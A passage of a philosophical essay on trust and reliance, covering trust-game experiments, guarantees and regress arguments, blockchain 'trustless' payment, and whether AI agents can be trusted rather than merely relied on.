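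Some evidence suggests that people can be worse off after a binding agreement ends than if they had never had one, which should not happen if such agreements only prevent people from learning. In *Undermining Trust and Cooperation* (2006), Laetitia Mulder and colleagues had groups play games in which each member could contribute to a common good or keep the money. Some groups had a penalty for not contributing, which the experimenters then removed. Members of these groups trusted each other less afterwards than members of groups that had never had a penalty. Perhaps they took the penalty as a sign that people would not have contributed without one.

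### Being on the receiving end

The experiments so far mostly examined the person doing the trusting. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) studied how control affects the person being trusted. They gave one student, the agent, 120 points and another, the principal, none. The agent could give up any number of his points, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum contribution or leave him free. Each agent said in advance what he would do in either case.

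When the minimum was 10, agents gave an average of 23.0 points if the principal left them free and 17.5 if he imposed the minimum. Since the principal received double what the agent gave, he got about 11 fewer points on average when he imposed it. When the minimum was 5, agents gave 25.1 points if left free and 12.2 if controlled. A minimum of 20 made little difference on average, because it forced the least generous agents to give so much more. Most principals chose not to impose the minimum. Each version had about 70 pairs of students.

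Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. They were in much the same position as Andy, whose friend had announced a penalty before he had done anything wrong that evening. Agents gave more when the experimenters, rather than the principal, had imposed the minimum. People therefore seem to have resented the decision to control them at least as much as the rule itself.

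Later experiments found weaker effects. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) ran four replications of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants in all. Some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but the loss was usually smaller than the principal's gain from the minimum. The original results are therefore a poor basis for advising employers to give up monitoring.

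The reaction also depends on what the control is for. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that the reaction was milder when the principal was protecting something that already belonged to him, or when the control wasn't aimed at one particular agent. Similarly, few people take offence at a lock on a neighbour's front door, but more would if the neighbour locked it only when they visited.

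These studies measured how generous agents were, which is closer to trustworthiness than to trust. A principal who imposes a minimum may be right to doubt the agent, but imposing it may also make the agent less generous. If the agent then gives exactly the required 10 points, the principal will probably conclude that the minimum was necessary.

### The price of betrayal

If trust is a bet, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a lottery decides the outcome, as long as the odds and prizes are the same. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) tested this in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*. You could take a safe option that gave you and another player 10 each, or gamble. If the gamble went well, you each got 15. If it went badly, you got 8 and the other player got 22. In one version, the other player had chosen between these two results. In another, chance decided what both players got. In a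 third, there was no other player.

The experimenters asked people for the lowest chance of the good result at which they would gamble. If the actual chance was at least that high, they gambled, and otherwise they got the safe option. In theory this gives people no reason to exaggerate, because asking for better odds than they need would only make them miss bets they would have liked.

The gamble offers a gain of 5 and a loss of 2. By the formula used for the loan to a colleague, the expected gain outweighs the expected loss if *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. When chance decided the outcome, people required a *p* of at least 0.32 on average if there was another player and 0.37 if there wasn't. When the other player decided, they required at least 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that, besides disliking the loss of money, people dislike being betrayed, which they called betrayal aversion.

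A defender of the betting model can treat betrayal as an extra loss, *b*. If we take the average answer as one person's and assume that she is otherwise neutral about risk, then

(2 + *b*)/(5 + 2 + *b*) = 0.54,

which makes *b* about 3.9. She minds the betrayal nearly twice as much as the loss of 2 that comes with it.

Insurance would normally refund only the 2, so she would still stand to lose 3.9 against a possible gain of 5. Even if the insurance were free, she would want *p* to be above about 0.44. Similarly, a lender who is averse to betrayal still has a stake in whether his colleague repays a fully insured loan, although the insurance seemed to remove it.

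The extra term makes the arithmetic work, but it may give up what made the betting model attractive. When you lose a lottery, you lose only money. A loss can feel like a betrayal only if you expected something *of* the other player, and Holton and Walker thought this expectation was what trust added to reliance. A theory that defines trust as a bet and counts the pain of betrayed trust among the possible losses seems to assume part of what it was supposed to explain.

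Other findings fit the idea that people mind betrayal itself. Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser (2012), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You*, kept the chance of betrayal the same but varied whether people would find out if their own partner had betrayed them. The prospect of finding out reduced investment by about a third. Bohnet and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the comparison with chance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people generally wanted better odds when the outcome depended on a person.

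The measure has problems, though. Few people have had to state the lowest probability they would accept, and some may have answered a different question, such as how many people *ought* to share. An average of 0.54 would be a plausible answer to that question. People may also dislike unknown odds, and strangers' behaviour might feel less predictable than a lottery even when the rules treat the two alike. Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker (2020) examine this second possibility in *Social and Strategic Ambiguity versus Betrayal Aversion*.

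The result can go the other way when people face a simpler choice. In *Betrayal Aversion versus Principled Trustfulness*, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2012) told people the odds and asked whether they would take the risk. When the odds were poor, people were more willing to risk money on a stranger than on a lottery. One explanation is that people feel they would insult a stranger by refusing to trust him. So it is unclear whether people usually want better odds from a person than from a lottery or will accept worse ones. Either result is a problem for the view that they care only about the odds and the money.

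Studies of individual differences point in a similar direction. If trusting someone were like any other gamble, cautious people should trust less. Nickel and Vaesen report that several attempts to find such a link mostly failed. The most thorough, by Avner Ben-Ner and Freyr Halldorsson (2010), found no correlation between any measure of people's attitudes to risk and any measure of their trust, though gender and personality did predict how they behaved. A missing correlation is weak evidence when both measures are rough, but these results don't support the betting model.

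### What the experiments measured

Part of the difficulty is that the researchers didn't all measure the same thing. Early experiments often counted cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma as trust. In this game, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. Nickel and Vaesen explain the objection that a player who cooperates may be trusting the other player, or may be trying to deserve the trust she thinks he has placed in her.

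The investment game, which Francesca and George played, avoids this by having one player move first. Joyce Berg and colleagues (1995), who developed it, found that many first players sent money to anonymous strangers and many second players returned some. But a first player might send money out of generosity, without expecting anything back, or for an odd reason like Francesca's. Questionnaires like the one Molm and her colleagues used avoid this problem, but participants decide for themselves what "trust" means.

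Despite these differences, the results are fairly consistent on how trust grows. People come to trust a partner who could have taken advantage of them and didn't. They learn much less about a partner who had no choice, so they may have little reason to trust him once the constraint is removed. The evidence on how trust declines is less consistent, because the effects of control are sometimes small and vary with who imposes it and why.

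Even if people need risk to learn whom to trust, it doesn't follow that trust *consists* in being exposed to risk. Someone may need a chance to cheat in order to show that he is trustworthy, but you don't have to doubt him afterwards in order to trust him. Finding a person who trusted without any risk wouldn't refute the definition of trust as accepting risk, though, because those who hold it would call her attitude confidence instead.

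The binding agreements in the experiments also removed both the partner's power to cheat and any doubt about whether he would. Pettit's objection depends on separating these, because he thinks you can trust a friend who has the power to fail you even if you have no doubt that she won't. To test that, an experimenter would have to make the truster certain of a partner who was still completely free to cheat. This seems hard to do with two strangers in an hour. A couple married for fifty years may be in that position, but the experimenter would still have to decide whether to call what they have trust.

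## Does a guarantee end the need for trust or move it elsewhere?

In these experiments, the experimenters enforced binding agreements. Outside a laboratory, courts, banks and insurers do this, and they could also let you down. If you insure the loan to your colleague, you no longer need to trust him to repay you, but you do need to trust the insurer to pay if he doesn't.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) agrees with McLeod that we don't need to trust where we have guarantees or proofs. But she thinks that "all guarantees are incomplete", so any measure for making people keep their agreements ultimately depends on trust. Auditors scrutinise accounts, examiners mark exams and the police investigate crimes, but she asks whether each of them is trustworthy. Locks, passwords and cameras also fail sometimes.

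Her argument is roughly this:

1. Every guarantee might fail.
2. If a guarantee might fail, you have to depend on either a further guarantee or trust.
3. You can't go on adding guarantees for ever.
4. So at some point you have to trust.

The second premise is incomplete, because you can depend on a guarantee without having a further one and without trusting anybody. Baier's customers kept buying food after the poisonings because they had no other shop. A chain of guarantees can also end in a thing, such as the steel in a lock, which can fail you but can't betray you. O'Neill says that at some point "we just have to trust", but this fits awkwardly with her discussion of tap water. People who seriously mistrust their water, she says, boil it or buy it in bottles. When people have no alternative, she thinks their behaviour is equally poor evidence that they trust and that they don't. Someone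 who has run out of guarantees may also have no alternative.

So a chain of guarantees ends in *reliance* that nothing else guarantees. Whether this reliance is also trust depends on who or what is at the end of the chain and on which account of trust you accept.

### How much is left over?

The question "Who will guard the guardians?" comes from a satire in which the Roman poet Juvenal attacked wives as unfaithful. *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* (2010) uses it as an example of a regress argument. On this argument, a husband who doesn't trust his wife gains nothing by hiring guards, because he can't trust them either. But if the guards are more reliable than he thinks his wife is, hiring them makes some difference.

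A regress is vicious if no step does any good until the next one is complete. A regress of guarantees usually isn't vicious, because each guarantee lowers the risk even without another behind it. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that your colleague defaults and a 1 in 100 chance that the insurer can't pay. If these are independent, the chance that both happen is 1 in 2,000. If another company, equally reliable and also independent, stands behind the insurer, the chance that you lose your money falls to 1 in 200,000. The chance never reaches zero, but it would probably soon be too small to worry you.

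The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose one year in a hundred brings a financial crash, in which your colleague and the insurer each have an even chance of failing. Their overall chances of failure can still be 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, but the chance that both fail is now about 1 in 370. A company that insures thousands of loans is especially likely to fail when many borrowers default at once, which is when its customers need it.

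The sociologist Shapiro (1987) writes in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* that one safeguard sometimes catches what another has missed, but a single failure can also start a chain reaction among institutions that depend on each other. She calls institutions such as auditors, licensing boards and insurers guardians of trust, and points out that they are trustees themselves. Companies that sell bonds, for instance, pay rating firms to tell investors how safe the bonds are. She reports that companies had started designing their deals to get the ratings they needed, and that some people in the business recommended a third rating to reassure investors. But a third firm paid by the same company may have the same reason to be generous.

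Even when the remaining risk is small, that means only that a loss is unlikely. If your colleague defaults, the insurer can still leave you 100 worse off by refusing to pay. If Pettit is right that vulnerability is the kind of risk trust requires, insurance may leave you with as much occasion to trust as before, but you would now be trusting the insurer.

### Hobbes's sovereign

As Nickel and Vaesen explain, Thomas Hobbes argued that without a government it is rational to treat everyone else as an enemy, and to cooperate with them only if you can guarantee that they won't harm you. His solution was a ruler powerful enough to punish anyone who breaks a promise. Such a ruler makes it reasonable to have confidence in other people, which Hobbes called "trust" but Baier would probably call "assurance". McLeod holds that a guarantee removes the need for trust, whereas Hobbes thought people couldn't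 sensibly trust each other without one.

Hobbes's subjects still have to depend on the sovereign. In *Leviathan*, they make their agreement with each other and the sovereign promises them nothing, so they can't accuse him of breaking his word, but he can still harm them. John Locke later complained that people who accepted such an arrangement would take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions.

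Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that the worst a government does to its people is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war. But either danger could be the greater one. In a community of 1,000 people, each person has 999 others to worry about. A sovereign replaces most of that worry with worry about one person, whose conduct everybody can watch. However, a dishonest neighbour can ruin only a few people before the others start avoiding him, whereas a bad sovereign can ruin all 1,000, and they have no way to avoid him.

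### Judges who are no better than anyone else

Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, uses a simple model to show that a guarantee can work even if the people who enforce it are no more honest than the people they control. This answers the objection that courts are unnecessary if traders are honest, and only add another person who might rob you if traders are dishonest and judges are no better.

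You decide whether to trust a trader. If you don't, you both get 0. If you do and he keeps his promise, you both get 2. If he cheats, he gets 3 and you lose 1. A proportion *P* of people are honest, but you can't tell which ones. Without courts, your expected gain from trusting him is

2*P* − (1 − *P*) = 3*P* − 1,

so trusting is worthwhile only if more than a third of people are honest. Cheats also earn more than honest traders, so Brennan expects honesty to decline until nobody has a good enough reason to trust.

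Now suppose that, if a trader cheats you, you can take him to a judge, whom the court picks at random from the same population. An honest judge makes the trader hand over 3, which gives you the 2 he promised you and leaves him with nothing. A dishonest judge decides the case at random and also takes an amount *X* from you, so on average you end up with ½ − *X*. Since you have already lost 1, going to court is worthwhile if

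2*P* + (1 − *P*)(½ − *X*) > −1,

or, rearranging, if *P* is greater than (2*X* − 3)/(2*X* + 3). If dishonest judges take 3.5, at least two in five people have to be honest. If they take 10, it is about three in four.

When enough people are honest, a trader knows that you would take him to court if he cheated you. He would get nothing from an honest judge and could expect at most 1.5 from a dishonest one, so even a dishonest trader would rather keep his promise and get 2. You can therefore deal with him safely, and because he never cheats you, you never go to court and dishonest judges never get a chance to take anything.

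So the regress is harmless here, because you can benefit from having judges without knowing whether any particular judge is honest, and without anyone guarding them. Brennan does add a court of appeal, to limit how much a dishonest judge can take without provoking an appeal the judge expects to lose.

Brennan admits that he has no satisfactory answer to two criticisms. His model assumes that people who are honest as traders would be just as honest as judges, although judges face much greater temptations. It also assumes that judges act only when one of the parties asks them to, and somebody would have to enforce that rule. He replies that some institutions require less virtue than others, and that virtue can be worth economising on even if it isn't infinitely scarce. This seems right, and it is compatible with O'Neill's conclusion, since Brennan's courts still need some honest people, though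 far fewer than you would expect.

### Was it trust to begin with?

The economist Oliver Williamson would have denied that insurance moves trust from your colleague to the insurer, because he would have seen no trust there to move. In a 1993 article, he argued that when people in business rely on each other because they have calculated that they will benefit, calling this trust adds nothing and is likely to mislead. He kept the word for close personal relationships in which people don't calculate. On his view, you took one calculated risk when you lent the money and a smaller one when you insured it.

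This describes the insurer quite well. You rely on it because it has reserves, a regulator and a reputation to lose, and you might feel the same way about it as about a well-built bridge. The description is less convincing for your colleague. You may have calculated the risk before lending him the money and also expected him, as a friend, not to cheat you. If he did cheat you, your earlier calculation wouldn't make you wrong to feel betrayed.

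Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005). Hardin holds that trusting people means thinking that they count your interests among their own. You can't know enough to trust more than a small number of people in this sense, but modern societies depend on cooperation among millions. Cook, Hardin and Levi therefore think that institutions such as contract law largely take the place of trust. They see this as a success, because they think a healthy level of distrust often serves people better than trust would.

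O'Neill could reply that people work in these institutions, and that somebody has to depend on those people. Cook, Hardin and Levi could accept this. Brennan's traders depend on the judges but know nothing about any judge's attitude to them, so on Hardin's account they don't trust the judges. O'Neill thinks we do place trust in water companies and hospitals whenever we use them despite having alternatives. Much of this disagreement is about what to call our dependence on institutions. The two sides also disagree about what institutions need from us. O'Neill thinks a culture of suspicion can damage the work of honest professionals, while Cook, Hardin and Levi think suspicion often helps to keep institutions honest.

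### "Trustless" payment

People who promote blockchains often describe payment by blockchain as "trustless". When you pay someone through a bank, you depend on the bank to keep an accurate record. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in common, so that no single company is in charge of it. If you pay in bitcoin, the best-known currency of this kind, the process is roughly as follows:

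1. You sign the payment with a secret key, which shows that it came from whoever controls the money.
2. Computers on the network check the signature, and check that you haven't already spent the same coins.
3. Operators called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing power. The winner adds the next block of payments to the record and receives a reward.
4. Each block contains a kind of fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who wants to alter an old payment has to redo that block and all the later ones.

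The 2008 paper that introduced bitcoin, under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, calculates how secure this is. If a dishonest miner has a share *q* of the computing power, and *q* is less than half, the chance that he ever catches up from *z* blocks behind is

(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*.

An attacker who has 10 per cent of the computing power and is six blocks behind has about a 1 in 530,000 chance of catching up. With 30 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 160. With half or more, he will catch up eventually.

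The mathematics may be as good as a proof, but it doesn't establish the value of *q*, so you have to assume that no miner, or group of miners acting together, controls half of the computing power. Many other blockchains replace miners with validators, who put up a deposit they can lose if they cheat. These systems need a similar assumption about how much of the money honest validators put up. You also depend on the developers who write and update the software, since most users couldn't check it themselves. If the payment depends on something outside the blockchain, such as the price of wheat, you depend on whoever reports it.

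In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about a third of its money. The program had only done what its code allowed. Ethereum's developers then released new software that moved the money to where investors could recover it, and most of the network adopted it. Investors who thought they were depending only on code were also depending on those developers, and many were probably glad that the developers intervened.

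Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers argued in 2020 that a blockchain is a "confidence machine" rather than a trustless system. It gives people something like what Luhmann called confidence, in which they take the system for granted instead of choosing whom to rely on. But it depends on the people who run and govern it to work properly. On this view, blockchains still require trust but make it less visible to ordinary users.

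In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes using blockchains for dealings between AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Nobody can imprison an agent for cheating or shame it into paying. So one agent would hire another by placing the fee in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money until certain conditions are met. When the second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the computation, the contract checks the proof and releases the fee. Xu says this requires no trust between the agents, "only trust in the contract's code and the blockchain's execution environment".

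For a purely mathematical task, the contract might be able to check everything that matters. But if the job is to deliver a parcel, somebody has to tell the contract that it arrived. Xu acknowledges that existing ways of doing this rely on data feeds that people operate or on trusted third parties. Xu also suggests running agents on special chips that can certify which code they ran, which would make everyone dependent on the chip makers. An agent could run the right code and still do poor work, and proving things about the agents themselves is much harder than proving that a payment went through. Finally, independent auditors would certify agents as safe, and "designated safety entities" could halt an agent's transactions in an emergency. These precautions may well be sensible, but the auditors and safety entities are guardians in Shapiro's sense, and a malicious or careless one could do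 great damage.

Reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, may make you less dependent on its developers, but you still depend on the tools that translate the code and on whoever built them. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed this in a 1984 lecture. He described a compiler, the kind of program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, that secretly added a back door whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. It also recognised its own source code and added both tricks to any new copy of itself. You could then read the source of both programs line by line and find nothing wrong.

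David Wheeler later found a way to detect this using a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. An attacker would then have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. You would still depend on your tools, but deceiving you would be far harder.

### When is it worth moving trust?

If guarantees usually move the need for trust from one party to another, you can ask whether you are better off depending on the new party.

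You are often better off with fewer parties to trust. If you buy from a hundred online sellers and your card company refunds you whenever one of them cheats you, you can largely stop worrying about the sellers and choose one card company carefully. Hobbes's sovereign had the same appeal, but you can replace a card company that treats you badly, which the sovereign's subjects could not do with him.

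It also helps if you have better evidence about the new party than you had about the old one. Sometimes only the new party has the evidence. Christianson, a computer scientist, imagines that Alice can't inspect a distant part of a computer system and so trusts Bob to tell her about it. If Bob is trusting Carol, Alice depends on Carol too, perhaps without having heard of her. But Alice doesn't need a view about Carol if she can trust Bob to choose well and to check. This helps her if Bob is a better judge of Carol than she would be. If he is as ignorant as she is, she is worse off, because his word makes her more confident without making her safer.

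In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, seven years after her Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that audits and similar checks should give people a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. Some checks do neither. A league table that ranks schools by their exam passes gives schools a reason to choose easier subjects, and it treats passes in every subject as equivalent, which many people doubt. Other checks may encourage good conduct without helping anyone recognise it. For example, doctors have to get patients to sign consent forms that many can't understand. Even if the doctor is trustworthy, signing such a form gives the patient no better evidence of it.

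O'Neill also points out that polls have generally reported falling trust over the decades in which these checks multiplied, and suggests that the checks may be the wrong remedy. This evidence is weak, partly because, as she argued in 2002, what people tell pollsters about trust is often a poor guide to whom they rely on. But she can show without the polls that a check nobody can understand is of little use to the people who are supposed to rely on it.

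Finally, it matters what happens if the new party fails you. Shapiro notes that when an American court appoints someone to manage the money of a person who can't do so himself, the manager has to buy a bond worth as much as the estate. If he steals the money, it can be recovered through the bond. Such insurance may make trustees careless, because they know someone else will cover the loss. But insurers have a reason to prevent losses, and may inspect the trustee's records or insist on a second signature.

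"Trustless" payment often compares worst with ordinary payment in the remedies it offers. Suppose you buy a bicycle from a stranger online. If you pay by card and it never arrives, the card company can take the money back from the seller. If you pay in bitcoin, nobody can reverse the payment, which helps an honest seller who worries about false complaints. But the blockchain guarantees only that the seller gets your money, not that he sends the bicycle, so you have to trust him more than if you had paid by card.

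## Can an artificial agent be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose an airline cancels your flight home. You give an AI agent your card details, tell it to get you home by Thursday for no more than £600, and go to bed. It may find a good flight or book one to the wrong airport, so you are relying on it under uncertainty and could lose money. But you are also relying on the weather being good enough for the plane to take off, and hardly anyone would say you trust the weather. So if you trust the agent rather than only rely on it, something other than uncertainty must make the difference.

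Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Trust might depend on the agent's motives, its responsibility for what it does, its obligations, or the freedom the truster leaves it. They also disagree about which of these software can have.

### Motives and blame

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists five things that trust between people can involve, including confidence, a belief that the trustee is competent, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal and the right kind of motive. He thinks AI can meet the first three. You may be confident in a capable booking agent, and you are vulnerable to it because it has your card. But he argues that it can only disappoint you, not betray you. If trust depends on goodwill, the trustee has to be moved by your counting on her, and Ryan thinks that nothing matters to an AI system. If trust depends on what the trustee ought to do,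 she has to be someone you could blame. Accounts that treat trust as a favourable prediction do allow for trust in AI, but Ryan regards this as reliance rather than trust. He points out that, on such accounts, women could also trust a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears legal penalties.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. He compares Brendan, whose GP has looked after him for fifteen years, with Stan, a burglar who has noticed that Jane leaves her house at nine every Monday. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. If a diagnostic program made a fatal mistake, Hatherley says, we would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, and it would be misguided to blame the program. If programs become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors ought to defer to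 them, and he worries that patients will then depend on something they can't trust.

This last step doesn't follow, because a patient whose doctor defers to a program can still trust the doctor to know when to defer, much as Alice could trust Bob to choose Carol well. *Medical AI* (2024), a reply in the same journal, raises three objections, the first being that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy.

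Trust may not require goodwill, even between people. O'Neill observed that you may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her. A sceptic could reply that a professional doctor at least recognises a commitment to her patients, while software recognises nothing. That may be true, but the argument then depends on what it takes to recognise a commitment rather than on goodwill.

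Ryan's description of AI is also out of date. He was writing about narrow systems, which do a limited range of tasks, and he says that their apparent emotions are responses somebody programmed in advance. A language model produces its replies from patterns it learned in training, and its developers often can't predict them. This doesn't show that anything matters to a language model, but a sceptic needs a better reason for denying it than that a programmer decided what the system would say.

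Ryan adds that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* describes a related fear of "ethics washing", the use of the word to make a product look ethical. Companies might well misuse the word, but blaming an AI wouldn't require blaming its makers any less. If a courier steals your parcel, you can blame the courier and also hold the delivery company liable. And even if it were dangerous for people to believe they could trust AI, the belief might still be true.

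### Wills, functions and climbing ropes

Ryan and Hatherley both cite Karen Jones's 1996 article in support of the goodwill requirement, but in that article she also wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She held that we can trust only things with wills, because only they can have goodwill, but she thought even firms and government bodies have wills.

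Jones's condition allows for trust in artificial agents but doesn't show that any of them meets it. A firm plausibly has a will because its directors and staff have wills, but a booking agent has no such members. If an artificial agent did develop goodwill, it would also be hard to tell. Ess (2020), in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, points out that designers can make a machine imitate signs of emotion, such as a nod or a tone of voice, and that people easily respond as if the emotion were real. He thinks it would be deeply deceptive to build machines that win trust in this way. If your booking agent apologizes for sending you to the wrong airport, the apology is therefore poor evidence that it cares about the mistake.

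Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion avoid the question of goodwill. In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), they restate their view that being trustworthy is being disposed to meet one's obligations. They argue that this can apply to software because software has functions, and anything with a function has things it should do, as a heart should pump blood. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to perform its function in the way selected by its designers or through its history of success. A perfectly reliable system could then be perfectly trustworthy without anyone having to doubt it.

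The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching, would seem as trustworthy as possible if it did this superbly by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that such a recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy gang member because he promptly carries out the murders his boss orders.

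I think this reply gives away too much. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but that doesn't help the people he is going to shoot. When you ask whether your booking agent is trustworthy, you want to know whether it will look after *your* interests. Its function may instead be to sell tickets for whichever airline pays the most commission. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that Simion and Kelp recognise functions that come from a designer's intentions and ones that come from a record of successful performance. An agent that stays in use because it gets travellers home might have a function that suits you. But learning that an agent fulfils its functions doesn't tell you much until you know what they are.

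The "should" of a function also differs from the "should" of an obligation. A heart should pump blood, but it doesn't wrong anyone when it stops. Kelp and Simion reply that people talk about trusting their cars all the time, and that their opponents have to treat this talk as mistaken. They also say that we need an account on which people can trust diagnostic AI, because patients will suffer if they refuse to use it. This is a good reason to encourage patients to use accurate programs, but, like Ryan's warning about irresponsible companies, it isn't evidence about what trust is.

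C. Thi Nguyen thinks we can trust things that have neither wills nor functions. The main example in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* is climbing. A novice keeps testing the rope and telling herself that it will hold. An experienced climber gives it no thought, which leaves her free to concentrate on the climb. Nguyen defines trusting *X* to do *P* as having an attitude of not questioning that *X* will do *P*. This attitude combines a disposition to take for granted that the rope will hold with a disposition to deflect questions about it. You can investigate a rope thoroughly before you trust it, but as long as you keep investigating, you don't yet trust it in this sense.

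Nguyen supports this with a car accident in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought no less of other drivers and relied on them just as much, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. He calls this a loss of trust. He also quotes people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake.

Nguyen admits that most philosophers he has talked to find "betrayed by the ground" bizarre, and he doesn't claim that we can morally criticise the ground. He compares the feeling to being let down by our own hands or memory, which we treat as parts of ourselves. So his account describes something real without contradicting the sceptics, who deny that AI can betray us in the way people do. He presents the attitude he describes as one form of trust among others.

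If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as it is on Nguyen's account, then a guarantee is one of the best ways to produce it. A climber stops thinking about her rope because modern ropes hardly ever break. Similarly, someone who has checked that a booking agent has no way to spend more than £600 may stop worrying about the price and, in Nguyen's sense, trust the agent more than before. In the thicker sense of trust, she no longer needs to trust it on that point.

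### What engineers mean by trust

Engineers and psychologists who study how people use machines usually start from a definition of trust that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed for people at work in 1995, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person because the truster expects that person to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The truster judges the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity.

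John Lee and Katrina See adapted this for machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help you achieve your goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), so the benevolence belongs to the designers. Their main concern was calibration, or trusting a system as much as its abilities justify. People who trust an autopilot too much fail to watch it, and those who trust it too little turn it off when it would have helped.

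In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021) say that you trust an AI system when you expect it to keep to a stated contract, such as being accurate or protecting your privacy, and you accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. They say trust requires risk. They call trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, which suggests testing whether trust changes when trustworthiness does. Suppose one version of a diagnostic program is right 95% of the time and another is right 70% of the time, and doctors accept 90% of the answers from each. The doctors trust both versions equally despite the difference in accuracy, so their trust isn't warranted, even when they are using the better version.

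These definitions are useful because researchers can measure what they describe. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that computer scientists still often define trust as a willingness to rely on a system's ability to do specific things in a defined context. It adds that people who trust AI also assume that systems will meet ethical standards, which a definition that mentions only ability does not clearly include.

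Hatherley's burglar example shows how broad these definitions of trust are. Stan plans to burgle Jane's house and expects her to help him achieve that goal by leaving at nine. He can't be certain that she will, and he will go to prison if she comes back early. By Lee and See's definition, he trusts her. He also meets the 1995 definition, since he is willing to be vulnerable to Jane because he expects her to do something that matters to him. Yet if she stays at home with a cold, he has little reason to complain that she let him down.

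Jacovi's contract at least gives the trustee terms to keep, but an AI system need not have accepted them. A contract also poorly suits the kind of job you gave the booking agent. Suppose the agent gets you home at 11.50 on Wednesday night for £598, but through two airports and with a nine-hour wait on a bench. It has met every condition you stated, but you would still think it had done the job badly, because you were leaving it to judge what a tired person would want.

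The definitions are also unclear about which kind of uncertainty they mean. If they mean a chance of failure, an engineer who improves a system gradually removes the conditions for trusting it, even though calibration is meant to make trust rise as the system gets better. If they mean the system's power to do harm, which is Pettit's second sense of risk, people can keep trusting it however good it becomes. For example, passengers in a self-driving car with a perfect record still depend on it for their lives.

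### Leaving the steps to the agent

Pettit's kind of vulnerability also requires the trustee to be free to betray you. The friend in his example could tell your secret, and only her own decision prevents it. As Ess explains, the philosopher John Weckert thinks trust involves a choice on both sides, which a ladder can't make. But Weckert also argues that some devices are, or will be, autonomous enough for us to trust them. An agent that chooses which airline to try, whether to pay for a refund option and when to give up and look at trains seems a much better candidate for trust than a ladder.

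In 2022, Nickel developed an account of trust in medical AI based on this kind of discretion. When a doctor lets a program settle whether a scan shows a tumour, without working out the answer again herself, she gives it discretionary authority over that question. The program's developers invited her to give it that authority, which commits them to its being fit for the purpose. This explains why she may have a complaint against someone if the program performs badly, while a person who relied on the weather would not.

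One difficulty is that you can also leave a decision to something you don't trust, such as a coin tossed to decide which of you drives home. You don't trust the coin, it seems, because it doesn't take account of anything, whereas a booking agent's choice depends on prices and connection times. So if discretion is to separate trust from reliance, the trustee has to be able to use it for reasons, or at least in a way that tracks the considerations you care about.

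*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) uses a much weaker idea of freedom. Burgess defines an agent as something whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine, and he explicitly denies that this involves free will. His agents include atoms and cells, so this kind of freedom can't be what distinguishes trust from reliance. From this definition he concludes that guarantees are impossible and that users should arrange alternatives in case an agent fails, which is sensible when booking a flight. He also thinks it doesn't help to blame a chatbot for a bad answer, since you took the risk of using it. If he is right, he has described something closer to reliance than to trust.

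A common reason for denying that machines have the right kind of freedom is that their programs determine what they do. Ryan discusses a story by Herman Tavani about Johnny, a robot chauffeur of the future. Tavani's wife has to get to hospital, and Johnny refuses to go through a red light. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, because the programming left Johnny no alternative.

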